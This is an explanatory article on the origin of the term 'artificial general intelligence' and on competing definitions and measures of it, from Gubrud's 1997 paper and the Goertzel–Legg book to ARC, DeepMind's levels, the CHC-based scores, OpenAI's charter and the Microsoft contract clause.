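# Artificial general intelligence: the origin of the term and the dispute over its definition

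## Where the term came from and what it was meant to replace

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that can handle the range of intellectual tasks that humans can. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which engineers build for one or a few tasks, such as playing chess. The phrase first appeared in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and war. A few researchers came up with it again around 2002 while looking for a book title, and the largest AI companies later made AGI their stated goal. Its exact meaning is still disputed. Competing definitions are based on a system's ability to learn, its scores on tests made for people, or the share of paid work it could take over. Whether AGI has already arrived depends a good deal on the definition used.

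### Generality before it had a name

The aim of general machine intelligence is forty years older than the term. In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues proposed a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS. They treated solving a problem as using a set of allowed rules to turn one expression into another. To prove a formula in logic, the program compared its current formula with the target formula and looked for a rule that would reduce the difference. If that rule did not yet apply, making it apply became a subgoal. In principle the same procedure could work on a puzzle or a piece of algebra once somebody had supplied the rules.

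GPS did not get far in practice. John McCarthy wrote in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* that this was because problems do not generally come as expressions to transform, and because most of the knowledge needed to solve them does not fit into transformation rules. He still credited GPS as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the subject matter.

McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had chosen generality as the topic of his 1971 Turing Award lecture. He could not put his thoughts into satisfactory written form at the time. He eventually published a 1986 postscript, where he called the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". One symptom was that a small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting it from the data structures up. Another was that nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. The medical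 program MYCIN had many rules for inferring from symptoms and laboratory results which bacterium was making a patient ill, but no way to express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. Programs of that type could apply rules to individual bacteria, but could not work out that canning is effective because heating a sealed container kills all the bacteria in it, however many there are.

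McCarthy wanted knowledge that would serve purposes nobody had planned for. His example was the fact that colliding objects make a noise, which can help someone make a noise, avoid one, explain one, or work out from silence that two cars did not hit each other.

By 1986 most of the field had turned from general intelligence to domain-specific problems. Pei Wang dates this shift to the 1970s and 1980s in his online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, since updated), and attributes it partly to the difficulty of the general problem. The symbol of the narrow approach is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, complained on Intel's podcast InTechnology that Deep Blue could not even play checkers and that the intelligence on display belonged to its engineers. His criticism is harsh, but it fairly represents what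 the people who later adopted the term AGI thought the field had lost.

### Gubrud's paper of 1997

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used the phrase in a paper about military security rather than AI research. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper for a talk, examines what would happen to the military balance if rival states acquired molecular manufacturing, meaning machines that build products molecule by molecule and can also copy themselves. An arsenal made by such machines would grow by doubling, so a state that started one generation late would face a force roughly twice the size of its own. Gubrud thought a generation might last as little as fifteen minutes. Each side would have strong reasons to start building first and, once the forces were in close contact, to strike first.

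Gubrud's paper also presents AI as a second source of the same danger. Gubrud argued that people limit war production because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. If computers replaced them, a production system could run without human labour, and such a system could replicate itself even without nanotechnology.

For that argument, Gubrud needed a name for the kind of AI that could replace people throughout an economy at war. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" by three conditions. The systems had to equal or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", be able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable for almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that they need not copy the brain's design and "do not have to be 'conscious'" or have any other competence that their work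 does not require.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper that credits Gubrud with the original use of the term, criticises his first condition because it concerns the machinery, whereas the other two concern what the machinery can do. A system that did all the work Gubrud had in mind on hardware simpler than a brain would not meet his definition, yet it would have every consequence he was worried about. Gubrud himself wrote that what matters is that the systems can replace human brains in tasks from running a mine or a factory to flying an aircraft or planning a battle. The usability condition is therefore the most important of the three, and it defines AGI by the work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI by work, but specifies "economically valuable" work instead of industrial and military work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes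 the two definitions together.

### A book in need of a title

The people who made the term common had not read Gubrud. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran AI companies, and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of chapters by researchers who aimed beyond narrow AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI, some of which he was doing himself, is also real AI in its own way. Around 2002 he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and would later co-found DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel felt it lacked pizazz, but nobody sent him anything better. He described the choice of name in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, and in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced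 AI.

In both of those accounts, Goertzel credited Legg with the phrase without hesitation. By 2020 he was less sure. In a podcast interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he said that either Legg or Voss had come up with it in a private email discussion, and that perhaps both believed they had invented it. Voss told InTechnology that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together in 2002. These accounts are compatible, because one person can suggest a phrase that three people then agree on. Legg has the better claim to having suggested it, given Goertzel's earlier accounts, but all of this is recollection from nine years or more after the event.

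According to the same podcast interview, Wang, another contributor to the book, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows Chinese word order, but the others rejected it because of how the initials GAI would sound in America. CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence* notes that the Chinese term Wang proposed keeps that order. The order slightly changes the meaning, since "general AI" is AI that happens to be general, while "artificial general intelligence" is an artificial version of something called general intelligence. Goertzel counted this among the term's merits, because psychologists already used "general intelligence", or the *g* factor, to mean what IQ tests are supposed to measure. The borrowing is loose, because the book was about the breadth of a single system, while psychologists inferred *g* from differences between people, having found that those who do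 well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

Goertzel had doubts about all three words. He thought that "artificial" suggests a tool, that "intelligence" has no agreed meaning, and that no real system will be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than others. Legg later helped write a formal measure of intelligence, which addresses the doubts about "intelligence" and "general".

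Springer published the hardcover of the book on 30 November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007, which is why most citations give 2007. Goertzel and Voss both misremembered the year as 2005. *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024), a short history of the term, dates the coinage to 2007, but the book's title was coined about five years earlier and the phrase about ten. It also quotes the book's editors, who defined AGI, "loosely speaking," as AI systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts. Gubrud's definition had not required anything like self-understanding, so the two origins of the term came with different definitions from the start.

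Goertzel learned of the 1997 paper some years after choosing the book's title. He wrote in a blog post that he first met Gubrud at the second AGI conference, "in 2010", but told MIRI in an interview that they met at the 2009 conference in Washington. The second conference took place in 2009 in Arlington, across the river from Washington, and the 2010 one was in Switzerland, so the MIRI version must be right. Goertzel also told MIRI that Gubrud had used the term only in passing, but the phrase is in the paper's abstract and Gubrud defined it. Still, Gubrud did not build on the term, and it caught on because of the book.

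### From a title to a research community

Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist mainly interested in extending human life, held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. About 40 researchers attended for free, and the organisers, mostly Klein, covered the costs. Goertzel later said he learned at the workshop how many AI researchers had ambitions of this kind but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. An annual conference began in 2008 at the University of Memphis, and a journal began in 2009 with Wang as its editor.

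Goertzel wanted these meetings to be neutral about method because he thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one particular approach. This made the community easy to join, but it also meant that members could use the same term for different goals. Wang reports that the early participants agreed only that intelligence should be studied as a whole rather than one problem at a time. They had no consensus on what AGI was or how to achieve it. Wang and Goertzel later wrote that working out exactly what AGI means is one of the things the field exists to study. That is a reasonable position for a research programme, much as biologists can work without an agreed definition of life. It became awkward only when people outside the field began to use the term in contracts and forecasts.

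The two men were clear that they meant a system with the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the right experience, not one that can already solve every kind of problem. Their definition excludes a machine that has a lot of knowledge but cannot learn, and might include one that has little knowledge but can learn anything.

### Strong AI and human-level AI

Other names were available in 2002, and the main one was "strong AI". It already had two meanings.

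The philosopher John Searle introduced the first in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He separated weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind, from strong AI, according to which "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things. Strong AI in this sense is a thesis about what programs are, and Searle thought it false. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching some symbols to others. Following the rules, he produces answers that nobody outside can tell from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer running the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks. One reply he considered was that the whole system understands, meaning the man together with his rules and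 paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, work outdoors, and still not understand a word of Chinese.

Goertzel gave Searle's use of "strong AI" as one reason to avoid the phrase, but he paraphrased it as the view that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. That is a rule for drawing conclusions from behaviour, whereas Searle was attacking the claim that running the right program is enough to make a mind, and that the program then also explains human thinking. Someone could accept either view and reject the other. The important point for AGI is that Searle's argument doesn't limit how well a machine can perform. In his Chinese room thought experiment, the answers are as good as a native speaker's, and the dispute is about whether there is any understanding behind them.

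The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" differently, to mean "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence" (*Long Live AI*, The Kurzweil Library, 2005). He expected the necessary hardware by 2020, based on an estimate of how many calculations per second would match the function of every region of the brain. His definition doesn't depend on whether the machine has a mind, and it is very close to what Goertzel meant by AGI. Goertzel objected to the wording. The natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which is a poor description of a program that beats grandmasters. Kurzweil avoided "weak" by contrasting "strong" with "narrow", but those words are not opposites.

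"Human-level AI" was also in use well before AGI, and people still use the two terms interchangeably. Strictly, "human-level" refers to a level of performance, while "general" refers to breadth. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, wrote of "human-level AGI", a phrase that would be redundant if the terms were synonyms. Gubrud had already seen a difficulty with the idea of a human level. He expected AI to bypass human equivalence instead of stopping at it, because a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would not tire, would have direct access to fast calculation and could be copied without twenty years of schooling.

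The terms differ in how they apply to a chess engine, a machine that is conscious but not very intelligent, and a machine that is versatile but not conscious.

| | AGI | Strong AI (Searle) | Strong AI (Kurzweil) | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | Skill at chess does not settle it | No | Only at chess, where it is far above human level |
| Conscious but dull machine | No | Yes, if its program alone gives it a mind | No | No |
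| Unconscious but versatile machine | Yes | No | Yes, if it covers the full human range | Only if it does the tasks as well as people do |

The dull machine's row includes the condition because Searle accepted that a machine could think. He held that brains are machines, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could also have a mind. If unusual hardware gave the dull machine its experience, the machine would not be evidence for strong AI in his sense.

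The versatile machine without a mind is the harder case. A defender of Searle's strong AI might say that it cannot exist, because any program good enough to make a machine so versatile would also give it a mind. The defender may be right, but we can judge whether the machine can run a factory or learn a new trade without settling that dispute in the philosophy of mind. Gubrud's definition leaves consciousness out for this reason. The 2007 book's "self-understanding" is less clear. It could mean that a system can report accurately on its own abilities and limits, which the versatile machine could do, or it could mean awareness, which the machine could not have. The second meaning would give the new term the same ambiguity as "strong AI".

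### High-level machine intelligence

People who survey AI researchers have mostly avoided all of these terms and asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest such survey in October 2023, questioning 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results and defines HLMI as achieved "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace's team also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be feasible, regardless of adoption.

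HLMI and full automation of labour are nearly the same idea. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116. A similar survey a year earlier had produced 2060 and 2164, so the gap was not unique to one sample. Grace and colleagues could not say what caused it. The preceding questions may have contributed. Before respondents gave a date for full automation, they had to estimate when particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and the difficulties of automating those jobs may have influenced their final answer.

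These forecasts date from 2023, and AI has advanced a lot since then. But the 69-year gap between the two dates comes from the wording of the question, not the state of the technology. HLMI at least has a written definition that every respondent saw. A forecast for "AGI" without one could refer to either of the milestones in the survey or to something else.

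## Definitions that try to measure general intelligence

A measurement of general intelligence would settle more than a carefully worded survey question, because anyone could test a system and compare the result. Researchers have proposed several such measurements since 2007. They disagree about whether to measure what a machine can already do or how well it learns, and about whether people should be the standard of comparison.

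### Success across all environments

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, went on to write a formula for intelligence with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Their paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), starts from an informal definition: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula gives each part of that sentence a symbol:

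Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, any rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, answers each action with an observation and a reward. One of the paper's examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent would notice after some rounds if they were biased. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and it can never exceed 1. Σ adds up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate, and the total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

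There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally. The measure weights each environment μ by 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. For example, people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not how difficult it is, and a complex environment can be very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

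Deep Blue scores badly on this measure. Chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in any other environment. Legg and Hutter argue that even an agent that just kept a table of which actions had led to reward would score higher.

That ranking seems right, but the formula does not always favour breadth. If there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would score 0.25. A generalist that earns 0.6 in all three would score 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.244, and would need almost 0.62 in each to overtake the specialist. Generalists do better under the full formula because they also earn some reward in all the remaining environments, but a few very simple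 environments can still outweigh many complicated ones.

An environment's simplicity depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to describe it. *Universal Intelligence* treats this as minor, because changing the machine lengthens any description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. If a different machine swapped the description lengths of the 2-bit and 5-bit environments in the example above, the generalist would still score 0.244, but the specialist would drop to 0.031.

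Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment where the reward is zero forever once the agent departs from that policy.

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory account of what a natural machine would be, which we would need in order to choose one instead. If we required a short translation to some standard machine, we would still have to choose the standard machine. Their result rules out treating the score as an absolute quantity, but it is less of a problem for comparing agents once everyone has agreed on a machine.

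No program can compute K in general, so any real test has to approximate it. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The justification for the weights also depends on Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The measure remains in use as a theoretical ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, describes AI progress as a rise in an agent's "hypothetical" Legg–Hutter score. Researchers cannot use the measure to determine whether AGI has arrived, because the formula has no threshold for AGI and nobody knows what a person would score.

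### Learning from little

Leike and Hutter also point out that an agent could do well on the measure by memorising an enormous table of what the best possible agent would do in every situation, up to some fixed number of steps. The formula does not distinguish an agent that works out what to do from one whose designers stored the answers.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that measuring intelligence requires separating skill at a task from the ability to learn new ones. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, he argues, developers can "buy" as much skill as they want at a given task, so that skill is little evidence of how the system would handle other tasks. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because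 its engineers supplied what a person would have had to learn.

Chollet uses this to answer the common complaint that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine masters a task that used to require it. In his view, skill at a fixed task has never been good evidence of intelligence in a machine, unless the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range.

He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The definition accounts for the range of tasks the system covers, how far they differ from what it has encountered before, what it knew at the start, and how much experience it needed. Suppose two systems start with no relevant knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent by this definition. If the first system's designers had built in a strategy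 for the game, the comparison would no longer show that it was more intelligent.

Chollet put the idea into practice in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles published with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule, such as filling in any enclosed area, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge meant to be close to what people are born with. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) argues that, with so few examples per puzzle, statistical pattern matching is ineffective and the solver has to infer a rule.

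AI models did poorly on ARC for several years, but reasoning models now score close to the maximum on the original version, according to *PotARCin* (2026). Chollet and his colleagues have released two harder versions. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, puts the model in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software connecting the model to the test.

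The main objection is that ARC measures skill at one kind of puzzle, and developers can raise that skill, like any other, without making a system more intelligent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Those systems are very unequal by Chollet's definition, but a ranking by accuracy would place them close together. *PotARCin* raises a related doubt about whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related cases. A defender can answer that ARC provides evidence of intelligence as Chollet defines it, but was never the definition itself. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, takes roughly this position and cautions that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI.

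### A grid of performance and generality

Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's definition both describe intelligence without setting a threshold for AGI. The Google DeepMind paper *Position*, which Legg co-wrote, sets thresholds by comparing systems with people. Its "Levels of AGI" form a grid with one axis for performance, which is how well a system does a task, and another for generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The grid divides generality only into narrow and general.

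| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | ChatGPT, as of 2023 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
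| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

These placements date from September 2023. A 2025 revision renamed level 4, previously called "Virtuoso". The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate people. A system's overall level is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays at a Competent level but were Emerging at most other tasks, which made them Emerging AGI.

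The grid does not take into account how a system works or whether it is conscious. *Position* gives practical reasons for this. Researchers have no agreed method for detecting consciousness, and today's language models perform well without learning as people do, so a system evidently need not resemble a brain. A machine's abilities are also easier to measure than whether it thinks, and they matter more for predicting its effects on the world. The paper does not require a system to have a body, but it does require metacognitive abilities such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It therefore includes part of what Chollet cares about, as one more required ability.

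*Position* sets exact thresholds but does not specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, suggesting only that the share will be very high but probably below 100%. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system that beats the median skilled adult on 80% of tasks is Competent AGI. *Position* argues that nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, so a benchmark has to be "living", with testers adding new tasks. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, since testers need only find things that people can typically do and the system cannot. This is a fair defence of the framework, but it means that later testers can still challenge a claim that a system has reached a level.

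Google DeepMind has since begun to fill in the list. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, memory, metacognition and social cognition. They propose testing systems and people on the same unpublished tasks, then reporting a percentile for each faculty instead of one overall score. The comparison group would be a cross-section of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas the 2023 grid used adults skilled at each task. Beating the median of that cross-section at translation, for example, is much easier than beating the median translator. So far this is a plan, illustrated with hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

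### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had already published a definition with both a list of abilities and scores. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To make this testable, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on how people's results on different mental tests correlate. The theory places general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities under it, and many narrow abilities under those.

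The definition adapts ten of the broad abilities and weights each at 10%. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. The test questions are often easy for people. In one, the system must judge whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps with mouldy contents is likely to know about the mould. In another, it must recall the ending of a story that the user showed it the day before. Physical skills do not count, because the aim is to measure the mind, not its "actuators or sensors".

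| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

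Both models are now out of date, and the web page on which Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed no others in August 2026. The 57% total therefore does not show how close current systems are to meeting the definition.

Adding up the scores can also hide a severe weakness. A system with nine abilities at 100% and one at 10% gets 91% by the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives about 79%, and the harmonic mean, which is harsher on low scores, gives about 53%. Fourati (2025) makes this objection to the definition in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, arguing that strength in one faculty cannot make up for the absence of another, because human abilities depend on each other and a complex system is only as good as its weakest essential part. He calculates that GPT-5 scores 58% by the arithmetic mean, one point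 above the published total, but 16% by the geometric mean. His preferred measure, which averages over a range of means from arithmetic to harmonic, gives 24%.

The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handles GPT-5's zero for memory storage. A single zero makes any geometric mean zero, so he replaces it with one millionth. Using 1% of a full score instead would have given about 39%. He also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results of roughly 10% to 18% on the second version of ARC, but the two scales are unrelated, so this may be a coincidence.

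Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves warned that a system could score 90% overall with nothing for memory storage and suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommended reporting the whole profile. The choice of mean affects how far away AGI appears to be, which is what most people used the 57% to judge. It doesn't affect what counts as AGI, because a system reaches 100% by any of these means only if it has full marks in everything.

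A deeper disagreement concerns workarounds. Developers compensate for missing long-term memory by giving a model a very long text to work from, and they reduce its factual errors by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality, and they test narrow abilities separately so that strength in one cannot hide weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like judging a person more intelligent for having a calculator. A model that kept reliable notes and consulted them could therefore score well on memory under Burnell's approach and poorly under Hendrycks's. The Google DeepMind approach is more consistent with judging systems by what they can do. Hendrycks's group also has a point, since it expects long texts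 to fail as a substitute for memory on work that takes days or weeks, but that is a prediction about performance that longer tasks could test directly.

A few tests reveal a lot about a person because human abilities are correlated, the pattern behind the *g* factor. Using human tests on machines assumes that their abilities are correlated in the same way. That assumption is unsafe, since GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without reference to psychologists' definition of it. The CHC-based definition is an exception, but it borrows the list of abilities without the correlations between them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates it highly for specifying who the machine has to match, but faults it for not stating whether the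 system must act on its own or only answer a person's prompts.

### Pass-or-fail tests

Some proposals define general intelligence by a feat rather than a scale, and the AGI Society includes three well-known ones in its list of proposed tests. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar home and make coffee. This tests perception, movement and common sense, but not mathematics or writing, and *Position* notes that it excludes any system without a body. Goertzel's robot student would enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. This covers much more learning but leaves out whatever universities do not examine. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which machines must do the jobs people ordinarily do. He meant to track the fraction of jobs they could do, so his test is closer to a scale than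 to a single pass mark. Like the definition in OpenAI's charter, it omits abilities that nobody pays for. The forecasting site Metaculus needed criteria strict enough to settle predictions, so its main question on general AI requires one system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, pass a broad examination of knowledge and solve a set of programming problems. It is harder for a specialised machine to do all of these than any one of them, but none directly tests remembering or learning over weeks. The model car would also disqualify a purely digital system that Google DeepMind's grid could rate as Exceptional.

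## AGI in OpenAI's charter, the Microsoft contract and national policy

Researchers and forecasters wrote the definitions above mostly for their own use, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote one that later went into a contract worth billions of dollars. Its 2018 charter uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it if the rival comes close to building AGI first, typically once the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise depends on the definition, because nobody can estimate that chance without knowing what counts as AGI.

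### The charter definition on hard cases

"Highly autonomous" does not specify how much human supervision is allowed. A system might draft every contract in a law firm, with a lawyer reading and signing each one. If the lawyer often corrects mistakes, the system cannot work alone. If she has not changed a word in a year and signs only because the law requires it, the system could work alone but is not allowed to. The phrase is better read as referring to ability, because otherwise a change in the rules on signatures could turn an existing system into AGI.

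The charter's phrase "outperform humans" leaves out cost. Suppose a freelancer charges $400 for a market report and 95% of her reports are usable, while a machine produces one for $2 and 60% of its reports are usable. If checking a report costs $20 and catches every bad one, a usable report costs about $442 from the freelancer and $37 from the machine. The freelancer would lose her customers to the machine, even though it writes worse reports. The machine would still fail the survey definition of high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to be both better and cheaper. It would probably fail the charter's definition too, since "outperform" normally refers to how well someone does the work.

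"Most" in the charter's definition of AGI could refer to workers, hours, tasks or wages, and the choice matters a great deal for physical labour. In an economy of 60 builders, cleaners and carers who earn $30,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $90,000 each, software that outperformed all the office workers but none of the others would cover 40% of the workers but two-thirds of the wages. The charter does not exclude physical work, which is plainly valuable, so this software would be AGI if we count wages but not if we count workers.

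Unpaid care makes the charter's phrase "economically valuable work" hard to apply. A childminder earns a wage for the same work that a father does unpaid for his own child. If only paid work counts, AI's share of all work could change when families switched between the two, even if no machine had improved. Valuing unpaid care at its replacement cost avoids this, but it is not obvious what outperforming a parent would mean.

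The definition is hardest to apply when AI changes the work itself. Suppose machines take over tasks that make up 60% of the value of all work, and competition cuts the price of those tasks by nine-tenths. If people buy no more of them than before, and the value of other work stays the same, the tasks' share of the total falls to 13%. The machines no longer do most of the economically valuable work, because they do it so cheaply. People also move to whatever the machines still do badly, which then makes up more of the total. Statisticians measuring inflation face a similar problem and often handle it by pricing a fixed basket of goods. A definition of AGI could likewise refer to the work people did in 2018, but the charter's definition doesn't include a year.

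OpenAI has described AGI in different ways. In its announcement of Microsoft's first investment, OpenAI (2019) described AGI as a system that can master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one human. A system expert in physics, law and a dozen other academic subjects would fit that description and still leave most paid work to people. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", which, read literally, includes a chess engine.

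*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief executive on 26 April 2026, repeats that the company's mission is to ensure AGI benefits humanity. It mentions "truly general AI" but neither restates nor replaces the charter's definition of AGI. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and highlighted the new statement's emphasis on society adapting to "each successive level of AI capability". The new statement omits the charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further, and this commitment does not depend on anyone being close to AGI. The charter, including its definition and promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

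### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, comes closer than most benchmarks to testing the charter definition directly. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, including animated videos, architectural plans, data analysis and small games. Half of them took a person more than about 11 hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer and must hand in finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

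The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. On 9 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

The 41.3% figure is a share of one sample of digital freelance work, so it does not show how close AI is to the charter's "most". The sample has no physical labour and leaves out projects that depend on talking to the client or working in a team. Success also means matching one professional, whereas the charter requires outperforming people. Human freelancers would themselves score below 100%, since a second freelancer would not always equal the first.

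The 2.5% figure was also a poor measure of distance from AGI. An agent that completed nine-tenths of an animation but ruined the rest failed the whole project, even if a person could have repaired it in an hour. This is a fair test of autonomy, but it gives little indication of how much human work the agent could save. The two figures are better evidence of how fast agents improved in thirteen months.

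### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Limiting the licences to pre-AGI technologies let OpenAI, which had a charitable mission, sell its early products without selling the AGI it existed to build.

The contract stayed secret until 2026, when it became an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The only change from the charter definition is that "systems" became "a system". A collection of specialised programs, such as one for bookkeeping and another for reading X-rays, could together meet the charter definition without any of them being general.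 The contract requires a single system to meet the definition, which is closer to what Goertzel and Legg meant by the term.

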